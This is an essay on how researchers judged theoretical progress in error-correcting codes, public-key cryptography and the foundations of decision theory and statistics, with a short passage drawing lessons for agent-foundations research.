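The distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ, and a code's minimum distance $d$ is the smallest distance between any two of its codewords. Repeating each digit three times gives the codewords 000 and 111, so $d = 3$, and a receiver who picks the nearer codeword can correct any single error. If $d$ is odd, the receiver can correct every pattern of up to $(d-1)/2$ errors. Minimum distance was an attractive target because theorists could calculate it exactly and prove theorems about it, and because a larger $d$ guarantees protection against more errors.

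However, minimum distance describes the worst case, while Shannon's theorem is about what usually happens. On a channel that flips 10% of the digits, a block of $n$ digits will contain about $0.1n$ errors, and a code that guarantees to correct them all needs a minimum distance $d$ of about $0.2n$. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound, the standard existence result for such codes, gives a rate of only $1 - H(0.2) \approx 0.28$, about half of the capacity of 0.53. If the channel flips 25% of the digits, the same method gives a rate of zero, although the capacity is still 0.19. A decoder can do better because most patterns of more than $d/2$ errors do not bring the signal closer to a wrong codeword. To get near capacity, a code needs few codewords at distances where decoding errors are likely, but its closest pair can be quite close.

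The algebraic decoders also began by rounding each received signal to a 0 or a 1, which discarded information about how clear the signal had been. Forney noted that this always loses about 2 dB when power is scarce. With such decoders, three classic early codes save only 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 dB at an error rate of 1 in 100,000.

The target also influenced which codes people studied. Theorists wanted families of codes in which $d$ stays above a fixed fraction of the length as the codewords get longer, without the rate falling to zero. They lost interest in the early Reed–Muller codes partly because they fail this test, though Costello and Forney now think these codes are "not so bad". The turbo codes that finally came close to capacity in 1993 fail it badly too, since their minimum distance grows only with the logarithm of the length.

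Algebraic coding still had practical successes. It produced Reed–Solomon codes in 1960, which were used in the Voyager spacecraft and the compact disc and are probably the most widely used codes of all. Turbo codes also have a drawback, because their small minimum distance makes their error rate fall more slowly once it is very low. But a funder who wanted to know whether the field was approaching Shannon's limit needed to ask for the remaining gap in decibels, which the field could already measure.

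### The space channel

Shannon's theorem had another practical problem. Most versions assume that noise affects each digit independently, but on telephone lines and radio links errors come in bursts. Forney mentions a channel whose errors came mostly from a noisy Coke machine near the receiver.

Then NASA began sending probes to other planets. The noise on a deep-space link comes almost entirely from the receiver's own electronics, and in every test up to 1970 it looked like white Gaussian noise, the textbook case. Forney called this "the theorist's dream". Coding helps most when bandwidth is plentiful and power is scarce, as they were here. The decoder, the complicated part of the system, could stay on the ground. A decibel often cost millions of dollars, so even a modest gain was worth having.

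The Mariner probe launched in 1964, which returned the first pictures of Mars, used no error-correcting code. Pioneer 9 carried the first such code into space in 1968. The decoder for its signals guessed the message step by step and went back to change its guesses when they stopped fitting the signal. The decoder ran as software on a small computer, at 512 bits per second, and gained about 3.3 dB, which more than halved the power the probe needed. Forney reported in 1970 that coding could multiply the data rate of a space link by four or more, and that the theoretical limit for this kind of decoder was 3 dB short of Shannon's.

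Information theory had changed little to suit space communication, an important new channel that happened to match its assumptions. This suggests asking of any idealised theory where its assumptions might hold, though nobody in 1948 could have predicted with much confidence that deep space would be such a place for information theory.

Forney also offered a reason why Bell Labs, where much of the theory came from, hardly used coding on its telephone circuits. Those lines had strong signals and narrow bandwidth. When the signal is strong, each extra bit per symbol takes about four times the power with or without a code, so the uncoded rate is a large percentage of capacity. AT&T's indifference was therefore sensible, but a 1986 standard for telephone modems did use a code, which gained about 3.5 dB.

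Even after the theory's successes in space, informed people disagreed about its value. Pierce wrote in 1973 that error-correcting codes were most useful in "rare special cases" such as the Mariner probes, and that the field had given some of its members "wisdom rather than knowledge". Forney was far more optimistic, but he had a commercial interest because his company sold decoders.

### Did a workshop declare coding dead?

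According to a well-known story, participants at a workshop in St. Petersburg, Florida, in April 1971 pronounced coding theory dead. The workshop did take place, but Costello and Forney could find no written record of it. The story comes from a magazine column that one participant, Bob Lucky, wrote about twenty years later.

Lucky recalled a single talk in which the speaker, whom Costello and Forney identify as Ned Weldon, said that coding theorists had become a small, inbred group that had lost touch with reality. Weldon illustrated this with a slide of rats in an overcrowded pen. The workshop as a whole did not endorse his claim. Irwin Jacobs stood up at the back, held out an integrated circuit and said that this was the future of coding. He was right, although he had a commercial interest in the matter because he had already co-founded a company that built decoders.

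Costello and Forney suggest that Weldon was really describing algebraic coding, which had reached diminishing returns. This reading is generous and has 35 years of hindsight behind it, but it is plausible because Weldon co-wrote a standard textbook on algebraic codes and knew that part of the field best.

### Gallager's codes

Robert Gallager had already described a much better approach in his 1960 MIT doctoral thesis and in a 1963 book.

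Gallager's codes consist of many parity checks, each of which requires a small set of digits to contain an even number of 1s. They are called low-density codes because each check involves only a few digits. The decoder starts with a guess about every digit and a weight for how reliable the guess is. If a check covers three digits and two of them look reliable, the third follows from them, so the decoder adjusts its guess and weight for that digit. It repeats this for all the checks until the guesses settle. The main danger is that evidence from a digit travels in a loop back to it and the decoder mistakes it for independent confirmation. Forney compared this to a rumour mill in a 2010 interview with MIT News. Gallager designed the codes so that short loops are rare.

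Hardly anyone used them for more than thirty years, for several reasons:

- **Hardware.** Computers in the 1960s were too slow to run the decoder on long codes. Even Codex, a company founded around codes by Gallager and James Massey, never seriously considered building it.
- **Missing proofs.** Gallager told MIT News that he had an inkling of how good the codes were but also suspected they might not be. He could show that complicated enough versions reach capacity, but thought nobody would ever decode those. Andrew Viterbi, in the memorial by Golomb and colleagues, says that researchers of the time expected to prove theorems first and try applications afterwards.
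- **Good rivals.** Forney's 1970 article cites Gallager's book among methods that had received little study because convolutional codes, the kind Pioneer 9 used, did better.
- **A supposed barrier.** The decoder on Pioneer 9 becomes hopelessly slow above a certain rate, called the cutoff rate, which can be as low as half of capacity. MacKay (1999), in *Good Error-Correcting Codes Based on Very Sparse Matrices*, recalls that many people believed no practical code of any kind could beat it.

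The citation in Forney's article shows that at least one leading expert knew of Gallager's book and had a reason to pass over it. The reason was good in 1970 but weakened every year as computers improved. Michael Tanner generalised Gallager's codes in 1981 and pointed out that they suited the new integrated circuits, but the field largely forgot his paper too. Costello and Forney admit that the neglect after the 1970s is hard to explain.

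In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes at a conference in Geneva. A turbo code encodes the same message twice, the second time in scrambled order, and two simple decoders pass their estimates back and forth. Their code came within 0.7 dB of the Shannon limit for its rate. Berrou and Glavieux came from electronics rather than coding theory, and had worked largely by trial and error. Many people in the audience assumed the result was off by 3 dB, but other laboratories confirmed it within a year.

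This led people to look for other codes with the same kind of decoder. David MacKay and Radford Neal invented one, generalised it, and then realised they had rediscovered Gallager's. By 2001 researchers had simulated a version of Gallager's code that came within 0.04 dB of the limit, having changed only how many checks each digit takes part in.

### What a fair evaluator could have known

In 1955 an evaluator could have known that the main theorem was almost certainly right, since mathematicians had begun to tidy up the proofs two years earlier, and could have calculated how far existing systems fell short. The question was also getting more precise. Elias had just shown that linear codes, which are easy to encode, perform as well on average as completely random ones, so theorists could search a much smaller space. The research was highly productive, but it had almost no practical use yet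 for error correction. Data compression was ahead, because David Huffman, an MIT student, had found an optimal method in 1952 that people still use. Nobody could have known whether long codes would ever be practical to decode, because integrated circuits and space probes did not exist yet. But it was already clear that research on decoders was more promising than applying information theory to birdsong.

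By **1970** the evaluator had flight results and Forney's charts. One chart compares two decoders for the same code, and the algebraic decoder does more than 3 dB worse at low error rates. This was enough evidence at the time to doubt minimum distance as the main target. The evaluator would probably have passed over Gallager's codes, as Forney did, which was reasonable given the computers of the time.

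In **1990** the programme looked successful and nearly finished. NASA's standard code gained 7.3 dB and was about 2.5 dB from the limit for its rate, and many experts thought the remaining gap could not be closed in practice. A careful evaluator could have questioned this, because the cutoff rate was a proven obstacle for only one kind of decoder. Forney had shown in 1966 that codes exist which approach capacity without an exponential growth in decoding effort, though he did not show how to construct them. The original objection to Gallager's decoder was that computers were too slow for it, and by 1990 someone could have rechecked this with a desktop machine and a few months of work.

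## How did cryptographers tell good theory from bad?

Cryptographers in the 1970s had nothing like Shannon's limit, against which information theorists could always measure a new code. Silvio Micali, who later helped to change this, told Ibaraki (*Interview with Silvio Micali*) that designers would build a cipher, try every attack they could think of, and eventually stop and trust that there were no others. By the mid-1980s theorists had much better standards for judging a new scheme, although almost nobody was implementing their work.

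### A question and half an answer

Before 1976, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to agree on a key through a safe channel, such as a courier. In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed doing without the safe channel. In a public-key cryptosystem, each user publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps a second key private to decrypt them.

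Diffie and Hellman had no complete system and called the problem "still largely open". But they showed how two people could agree on a key over a line that others can hear. Everyone knows a large prime $p$ and a number $g$. One person picks a secret $a$ and sends the remainder of $g^a$ on division by $p$. The other picks a secret $b$ and sends the remainder of $g^b$. Each raises what they receive to their own secret power and takes the remainder again, so both end up with the remainder of $g^{ab}$. Nobody knew a fast way for an eavesdropper to compute this. *Some Quotes* records that J. S. Joel, who reviewed the paper, was "unconvinced" by its techniques.

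Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman supplied a full construction, RSA, a year later. The public key is an exponent $e$ and a number $n$ that is the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message $m$, the sender computes $m^e$ modulo $n$ (the remainder on division by $n$). The key's owner can use the primes to recover $m$, and nobody knew how to do this quickly without them. Still, nobody had specified what a secure cryptosystem has to achieve.

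### A leak at the card table

The RSA inventors also proposed a way to play poker by telephone. Players represent cards as numbers and encrypt a card $a$ as $a^e$ modulo a prime, where $e$ is odd and secret. In a historical talk, *Zero knowledge probabilistic proof systems*, Shafi Goldwasser recalls that Richard Lipton found a flaw in this scheme. If $a$ is a square, say $a = x^2$, then $a^e = (x^e)^2$ is a square too, and if $a$ is not a square, neither is $a^e$. Anyone can quickly test whether a number is a square modulo a prime, so an opponent who can't read a card may still learn, for example, that it is one of the high ones.

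Goldwasser and Micali were graduate students at Berkeley when they set out to repair the game. They realised they first had to define what the encryption should hide. Their 1982 paper, *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, required that an attacker who knows the encryption algorithm and sees the ciphertext "cannot obtain any information about the cleartext".

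### Security as a game

Cryptographers now usually make this requirement precise as a game:

1. The user generates a public and a private key and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses any two messages of equal length, $m_0$ and $m_1$.
3. The user flips a coin and encrypts one of them.
4. The attacker sees the ciphertext and guesses which message it contains.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so what counts is the attacker's advantage,

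$$\left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

A scheme is secure if every attacker with a feasible amount of computing time has a negligible advantage, meaning that the advantage shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the key length as the keys get longer. The definition must limit computing time because an attacker with unlimited time could always work out the private key from the public one.

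The attacker wins this game immediately against plain RSA by encrypting $m_0$ with the public key and checking whether the result matches the ciphertext. The same attack works against every public-key scheme that always encrypts a given message to the same ciphertext, so secure public-key encryption has to be randomized.

In *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Shafi Goldwasser* (Rosen, 2017), Goldwasser says that when she and Micali had a way to hide single bits, Richard Karp asked them about other partial information. They answered by defining semantic security. Micali's example is that he exclaims "Mamma mia!" 10% of the time, so anyone who guesses that he has just said it will be right 10% of the time. Encryption is semantically secure if seeing the ciphertext does not noticeably improve guesses about this or any other fact. This definition is equivalent to the one based on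 the game. For instance, if a ciphertext helped someone guess whether a card was red, they could choose a red and a black card as $m_0$ and $m_1$ and win the game more than half the time.

By 1986 cryptographers had three very different formal definitions of security for public-key encryption, and *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan 1986) compared them. Micali told Ibaraki that four definitions are now known to be equivalent, and saw this as a sign that the notion is robust. Mathematicians had the same kind of evidence in the 1930s, when rival definitions of an effective method turned out to be equivalent.

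### What a reduction proves

Goldwasser and Micali next needed a scheme that met the definition. Their scheme uses a number $n = pq$ whose prime factors only the owner knows. With the factors, the owner can quickly tell which numbers are squares modulo $n$. The owner also publishes a non-square $y$ that passes the easy tests for being a square. The sender picks a random $r$ for each bit, then sends $r^2$ modulo $n$ to encrypt a 0 or $yr^2$ modulo $n$ to encrypt a 1.

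Suppose an attacker can tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 just 51% of the time. We can use this attacker to find out whether a number $z$ that passes the easy tests is a square. We multiply $z$ by 100,000 random squares, which gives 100,000 random-looking numbers that are all squares if $z$ is a square and all non-squares if it is not. We show these to the attacker and count how often the attacker answers "0". Then we do the same with 100,000 numbers we know are squares. The two rates should match if $z$ is a square and differ by about two percentage points if it is not. The chance of drawing the wrong conclusion is less than one in 10,000.

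This argument is called a reduction. It proves that even a slight leak in the encryption would give a fast method for recognising squares modulo $n$, but it does not prove that no such method exists. The only evidence for that was that people who knew the subject had not found one. Goldwasser and Micali asked the number theorist Derrick Lehmer how he would guess whether a number was a square, and he said he would bet on "square" if the number was small, but that he was not a betting man. They published anyway, and Micali thinks the whole approach might have collapsed if someone had refuted their assumption within two or three months.

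The reduction still made the scheme much easier to judge. Instead of having to imagine every possible attack, people could ask how hard one clearly stated problem in number theory was.

### Why the definition mattered more than the scheme

The scheme was impractical because it turns each bit of the message into a number as long as $n$. If $n$ has 1,024 bits, a one-kilobyte message grows to about a megabyte. Other cryptographers soon found schemes based on different problems but kept the definition.

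In 1949, Shannon defined perfect secrecy as encryption that leaves the odds of every possible message unchanged. Public-key encryption can't achieve that against unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and Micali, who did not know of his definition, in effect found a version that public-key encryption can satisfy. *Proofs Probable*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the view that they were the first to ask what exactly cryptography was trying to accomplish, but this overlooks Shannon's work.

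Goldreich writes in *Preface to Shafi & Silvio's book* (2019) that Goldwasser and Micali's paper set the pattern for later work in the field, in which researchers first develop a robust definition and then prove, from better understood assumptions, that a scheme meets it. Once the definition was fixed, competitors could compare schemes, and referees knew what a new paper had to prove. Theorists could also correct each other's intuitions. For example, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest constructed a digital signature scheme that was provably unforgeable even if attackers could request signatures on messages of their choice. Many had believed this was impossible because they thought the proof itself would show the attacker how to forge. Micali's summary is that what people apply is "not a theorem but a theory".

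Goldwasser told Rosen that in those years she felt no pressure to find practical motivation for her work. She and her colleagues told stories about friends and foes identifying each other by radio, mostly to help readers follow a new subject.

### Did conferences reject zero-knowledge proofs?

Poker players also need to prove that they followed the rules without revealing their secrets. This problem led Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff to zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing else.

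Suppose a prover knows an $x$ with $x^2 = y$ modulo $n$ and wants to show that $y$ is a square. The prover picks a random $r$ and sends $z = r^2$. The verifier flips a coin and asks for a square root of either $z$ or $zy$, and the prover replies with $r$ or $rx$. If $y$ is not a square, then $z$ and $zy$ cannot both be squares, so the verifier catches a cheating prover at least half the time in each round, and the chance of surviving 20 rounds is less than one in a million. Yet the verifier learns nothing about $x$, because anyone could write a convincing transcript without knowing it, by choosing the coin flip first and then picking a $z$ for which they can answer that question. Goldwasser said in her talk that defining knowledge was too hard, so she and her colleagues defined what it means to gain none.

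The paper is famous for having been rejected repeatedly before it appeared in 1985. Participants' recollections support this, but the number of rejections is uncertain. Goldwasser remembered "like 6-7 times". Goldreich, who worked with the authors at MIT, writes that most researchers failed to understand the idea for three years, and that the conference that finally accepted the paper put it in a session on formal verification. *Guest Editor's Introduction* (Crépeau, 1996) reprints a note in which Micali says that all conferences "systematically rejected" such proofs. He exaggerates, since he also says in the note that Eurocrypt accepted a related protocol by Michael Fischer, Micali and Rackoff in 1984. All these accounts come from the authors and a close colleague, who had no reason to understate the rejections.

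The version of the zero-knowledge paper that people now admire differs somewhat from those the referees rejected. Rackoff joined later and improved the paper, and an early version relied on an unproven assumption that the final version did not need. The 1982 paper on encryption was accepted at the first attempt, perhaps because its readers already wanted better encryption. The zero-knowledge paper shared the first Gödel Prize, as ACM SIGACT's *1993 Gödel Prize* records.

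### Attack as a test

Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a rival to RSA in 1978. Its public key is a list of numbers, the message determines which of them to add up, and the ciphertext is the total. Working out which numbers on a list add up to a given total is NP-complete, which means a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

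The owner begins with an easy list, such as 2, 3, 7, 14, in which each number exceeds the sum of those before it. To disguise it, the owner multiplies each number by 17 and takes the remainder modulo 31, which gives the public list 3, 20, 26, 21. The message 1011 selects the first, third and fourth numbers, so the ciphertext is 3 + 26 + 21 = 50. To decrypt it, the owner multiplies 50 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and gets 23 modulo 31. The only numbers on the easy list that add up to 23 are the first, third and fourth (2, 7 and 14), so the message was 1011. A real key would use about a hundred much larger numbers.

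Shamir broke the system in 1982 (McCurley, 1998, *More cryptographic milestones*). Using only the public list, he could quickly calculate a multiplier and a modulus that made the list easy again. The NP-completeness theorem was correct but irrelevant, because it concerns the hardest lists and Merkle and Hellman had used disguised easy ones. They had no reduction showing that breaking their lists was as hard as solving the general problem.

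Shamir could show that the system was insecure without waiting for anyone to use it, and people who disagreed about what makes a theory valuable could still agree that he had broken it. Surviving attack is much weaker evidence than a successful attack, because it depends on who has tried. SIKE, an encryption scheme based on a 2011 proposal, had reached the fourth round of a US standards competition when two researchers broke it in 2022. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core.

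### When proofs mislead

The game described above omits attackers who can send ciphertexts to a server and learn from how it responds, as real attackers sometimes can. Cryptographers therefore adopted a stricter game, in which the attacker may request decryptions of anything except the ciphertext they have to identify. An attacker can win this game against Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme by multiplying the ciphertext by a random square, which disguises it without changing the hidden bit, and asking for the decryption. The agreement among the early definitions had not revealed this gap, because they all omitted this kind of attack.

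In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a method of mixing a message with random padding before applying a function such as RSA. People took their paper to prove that, with any function of the right kind, OAEP resists attackers who can get other ciphertexts decrypted, and industry standards adopted it. In 2001 Victor Shoup, in *OAEP Reconsidered*, found a gap in the proof and showed that no standard argument could fill it for all such functions. The same year Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, in *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, gave a different proof for RSA, the most important case, using special properties of that function. Users had relied on a faulty proof for seven years and were lucky that OAEP with RSA could be proved secure another way.

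Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have spent many years collecting such cases. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, they put "proofs" in quotation marks and class many of their examples as cases of inadequate definitions. A proof covers only the attacks that its definition of security includes. If the definition omits timing, for example, the proof offers no protection against an attacker who can measure how long a device takes to decrypt.

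They also object to reductions that are too inefficient. Suppose it takes $2^{100}$ steps to factor a key, and a reduction has to run the attacker $2^{50}$ times. The theorem then excludes only attackers who need fewer than about $2^{50}$ steps, which is a few days' work for a desktop computer. In an earlier paper they applied a well-known theorem about a random-number generator to recommended key sizes, and found that it ruled out only attackers with a negative running time.

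Goldreich makes the main counterargument. Rules of thumb make sense for engineers who know the environment their product will face, but an attacker chooses the environment and will probably do exactly what the designer dismissed. Goldreich helped create the theory, so he is not neutral, but Merkle and Hellman's system supports him. The OAEP case partly supports him too, because Shoup could find the error only because Bellare and Rogaway had made an exact claim. A proof of security is a precise claim that outsiders can check, though Koblitz and Menezes are right that it is not a guarantee. An evaluator should find out whether capable people have tried to refute it.

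### Two answers that took decades

In RSA, multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the product of the messages, since $m_1^e\, m_2^e = (m_1 m_2)^e$. In 1978 Rivest, Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked whether some scheme would allow any computation on data that stays encrypted. A scheme that can add and multiply encrypted bits would be enough. In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, multiplying two ciphertexts adds the encrypted bits modulo 2. According to Goldreich, people at the time saw this more as a flaw than an advantage.

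Craig Gentry, a doctoral student at Stanford, constructed the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009. Its ciphertexts contain a little random noise, which grows with every operation until decryption fails. Gentry had the scheme run its own decryption procedure on encrypted data, which produces a fresh ciphertext with less noise. Early versions were extremely slow. For most of the 31 years before Gentry's construction, an evaluator would have seen little progress towards a fully homomorphic scheme and no proof that one was possible. But leaving a well-stated question open required almost no resources, and people who were paid to do other work could return to it whenever they had a new tool.

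That tool came from lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the shortest step between two points in a grid is easy in two dimensions but seems very hard in several hundred. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that anyone who could solve certain randomly chosen lattice problems could also solve the hardest cases of related ones. Merkle and Hellman had lacked this kind of guarantee.

The first encryption schemes built on Ajtai's idea were far too bulky to use. Oded Regev found a more convenient problem in 2005, and lattices became more attractive as people began to worry about quantum computers, which could factor large numbers quickly. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three standards for encryption and signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, and two of them use lattices. Engineers chose the key sizes by estimating how much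 computation the best known attacks would need, because the reductions are too inefficient to guarantee anything at practical sizes. Ajtai's theorem gave people a reason to work on lattices, but their confidence to deploy the result came from decades of attempted attacks.

### What a field without attackers can copy

Agent foundations has no attackers and no stock of famous hard problems, but its researchers can still state definitions in a way that lets others refute them. A group that proposes a definition of a goal could list in advance some systems that clearly have goals and some that clearly don't, and invite rival groups to find one that the definition misclassifies. The theorem about rocks in the toy case was an attack of this sort. The results will be less decisive than in cryptography, because someone who breaks a cipher can display the secret message, while an objection that a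 definition gives goals to thermostats works only if others agree that this is absurd.

Theorists can also borrow the indirect approach to definitions. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff made progress without defining knowledge, and defining when two systems have the same goals may likewise be easier than defining a goal. If several groups start from different intuitions and arrive at equivalent definitions, that is some evidence they have found something real, though they may all have left out the same thing, as the early definitions of security did.

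Reductions are harder for other fields to copy. Researchers in any mathematical subject can prove that solving one problem would solve another, and such proofs help them decide what to work on. But a reduction to factoring reassured cryptographers because generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to factor large numbers quickly. A reduction to a problem that a dozen people posed last year provides almost no reassurance. To change that, a young field has to state its problems clearly enough for outsiders to attempt them, as Diffie and Hellman did in 1976.

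## What did decision theory and the foundations of statistics deliver?

Researchers working on the foundations of decision theory and statistics first produced definitions of rational belief and choice, and axioms to support them. They had no concrete target to work towards, such as a cipher to break or a capacity limit to approach. Some of their work was used within months and some only after decades. One of the most influential books failed to do what its author had promised.

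### Belief, utility and loss

In *Truth and probability*, an essay written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1931) proposed to measure how strongly people believe something by the bets they would accept on it. He argued that beliefs measured this way must obey the laws of probability to be consistent. Suppose Ann thinks rain tomorrow has a 60% chance and no rain also has a 60% chance. She will pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60 pence for one worth £1 if it doesn't. Anyone who sells her both tickets makes 20 pence whatever the weather.

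The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti held a similar view, and in 1937 he showed how personal probabilities relate to learning from data. If you think the order of results in an endless series of coin tosses doesn't matter, you must bet as though the coin had a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads, and revise your opinion about that chance as the tosses come in.

Ramsey and de Finetti said what probabilities are. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with choice in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), to which they added a proof in 1947. Daniel Bernoulli had proposed in the eighteenth century that people maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Critics asked why only the average should matter and not, for example, the spread. In a modern version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer, a person's preferences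 among lotteries satisfy three axioms:

1. The person can rank any two lotteries, and the rankings never go round in a circle.
2. Preferences are continuous, so a tiny enough change in the probabilities never reverses a strict preference.
3. If the person prefers lottery $p$ to lottery $q$, they also prefer a gamble that gives $p$ with some probability and a third lottery $r$ otherwise to a gamble that gives $q$ with the same probability and $r$ otherwise. This is the independence axiom.

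The expected utility theorem states that preferences obey these axioms exactly when we can give each outcome $x_i$ a utility $u(x_i)$ such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher

$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i).$$

The person does not have to calculate anything, because the utilities only summarise their preferences. According to HET Website's *The Early Debates*, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms implied the independence axiom without stating it, and economists made it explicit between 1950 and 1952.

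Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, applied similar ideas to data. Giocoli (2011) recounts in *From Wald to Savage* that a US Navy captain complained in 1943 about tests of naval shells that went on for thousands of rounds after an expert could see the answer. By April of that year, Wald had devised a test that checks after each observation whether to accept, reject or continue. It was so useful that the government kept it secret until 1945. His general theory, set out in a 1950 book, treats every statistical problem as a choice of action that may lead to a loss. Wald suggested minimising the largest expected loss, which is called the minimax rule. He also proved that, under fairly general conditions, for any method of deciding from data there is a Bayesian method that does at least as well whatever the truth is. A Bayesian method starts with probabilities for the possible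 truths and updates them on the evidence. Wald did not believe in such starting probabilities and used them only as a mathematical tool.

Leonard Savage, who had worked in the same wartime research group, combined these ideas in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, second edition 1972). Von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken probabilities as given, but Savage began only with preferences among acts whose results depend on unknown facts. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms chooses as if they assigned definite probabilities to those facts and utilities to the results, and maximised expected utility. Savage noted that Ramsey's essays had had relatively little influence, although they were very close in spirit to the first chapters of his own book.

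### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that many people make in a way that is inconsistent with the theorem. The prizes are in millions of francs. *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014) reports that Savage valued 100 million francs at about $285,000.

- First choice: A gives 100 for certain. B gives 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.
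- Second choice: C gives 100 with probability 0.11 and otherwise nothing. D gives 500 with probability 0.10 and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A, because they don't want to risk a certain fortune, and then D, because 10% and 11% feel about the same. Set the utility of nothing at zero. Preferring A to B means that

$$u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.89\,u(100),$$

and therefore $0.11\,u(100) > 0.10\,u(500)$. Preferring D to C means that $0.10\,u(500) > 0.11\,u(100)$. No utilities satisfy both.

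Savage made it easier to see which axiom is responsible by turning the gambles into a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Within each choice, the last column is the same for both gambles, so by the independence axiom it should make no difference. Without that column the two choices are identical, so someone who picks A should also pick C.

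Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, collects the evidence on how people choose. Allais polled 101 people in 1952 and found that 46% violated the theory. In five studies done more carefully between 1968 and 1979, the figure ranged from 27% to 61%, although the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found the 61%, had adjusted the prizes to produce violations. Most violators choose A and D, hardly ever B and C, which suggests they are not just being careless. The violations could mean either that independence is false or that people don't treat a lottery over lotteries like the equivalent simple lottery, but most theorists blame independence.

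This counts against expected utility as a description of behaviour. However, Mongin read the proceedings of a 1952 Paris conference and found that nearly everyone there except Milton Friedman had already given up the descriptive claim. They disagreed about whether a rational person should maximise expected utility, and Mongin argues that Allais aimed his example at that question. Heukelom thinks instead that Allais treated every axiom as a claim that observations could refute. Mongin's case seems stronger, because Allais told the conference that the problem lay in how a rational man should behave "and nowhere else".

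Savage himself chose A and D at first. After thinking about the tickets, he switched from D to C and said he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because another $93.85 seems trifling, until he realises he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. Allais could reply that a prudent person values certainty, and that an 11% chance means something different when the other 89% also brings a fortune. Savage's table does not refute this, because only those who already agree that the last column is irrelevant will find it persuasive. Later defenders of the axiom argued that people who violate it will make plans and abandon them halfway. Mark Machina answered in 1989 that this argument assumes that such people should ignore risks they have already run.

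A defender can also save the theory by describing the outcomes differently. If "nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" is worse than plain "nothing", then choosing A and D violates no axiom. Savage discussed a pilot who risks his life in a stunt, apparently for nothing but perhaps to prove his courage. He admitted that such reinterpretations can make the theory tautological. If we allow enough of them, everything maximises something, as in the toy theorem about rocks.

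The axioms still made the dispute much more precise. Before 1944 a critic could say only that expected utility seemed arbitrary. By the 1980s theorists knew which assumption to relax and had several alternatives that relaxed it, including Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. Judged by how much it sharpened the field's questions, Allais's counterexample was among the most productive results, though most decision theorists took about 25 years to treat it as more than a curiosity.

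### What Savage promised

Savage wrote his book to give statistics a new foundation while keeping its methods. Most statisticians in 1954 were frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a long series of repetitions and so do not assign a probability to a single hypothesis. Savage thought this view was inadequate but admired the methods it had produced. He wrote that anyone who rejected the view had to either discredit the methods or show that they fitted the alternative, and he promised to do the latter.

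In Giocoli's reconstruction of Savage's plan, the first seven chapters of the book develop the theory of rational choice. The later ones reinterpret Wald's minimax rule as a compromise for groups whose members hold different opinions. The group picks the act that minimizes the largest loss any member expects. Savage then hoped to use this rule to justify the standard methods one by one, and finally to replace the rule with expected utility wherever opinions were definite enough.

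Savage had some success with point estimates, which are single best guesses, but he could not find a decision problem to which an interval estimate was the answer. An engineer choosing the height of a flood wall can act on a best guess, but a statement that the river will probably crest between 3.1 and 3.5 metres does not specify a height. Giocoli notes that the book then stops abruptly, without a conclusion.

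In the preface to the second edition, Savage wrote that for one method after another the book "reluctantly admits that justification has not been found". He added that "Freud alone could explain" how his promise had survived so many revisions. By then he had concluded that many standard methods could succeed only approximately and by accident.

Meanwhile economists had adopted the first seven chapters. Expected utility with personal probabilities became their standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, and John Harsanyi and others later built much of game theory on it. Giocoli calls this an unintended triumph that came out of a fiasco.

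Savage failed if his question was how to justify the frequentist methods, but if he was asking whether a theory of rational choice justifies them, he made a lot of progress towards the answer "mostly not". The second reading is fairer, because an honest attempt to derive one body of ideas from another is informative whether or not it succeeds. Giocoli writes as though Savage had proved that no justification exists, but Savage made only the weaker claim that he had not found one.

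The success in economics deserves less weight when judging the original proposal, since nobody in 1950 would have funded Savage for that reason. Giocoli also suspects that the theory spread partly because business schools were teaching it, which would be weak evidence of its merits. People still read the failed half of Savage's book only because the other half succeeded. Programmes that miss their aim and yield nothing else usually leave no published admission of the failure.

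### Useful methods without agreed foundations

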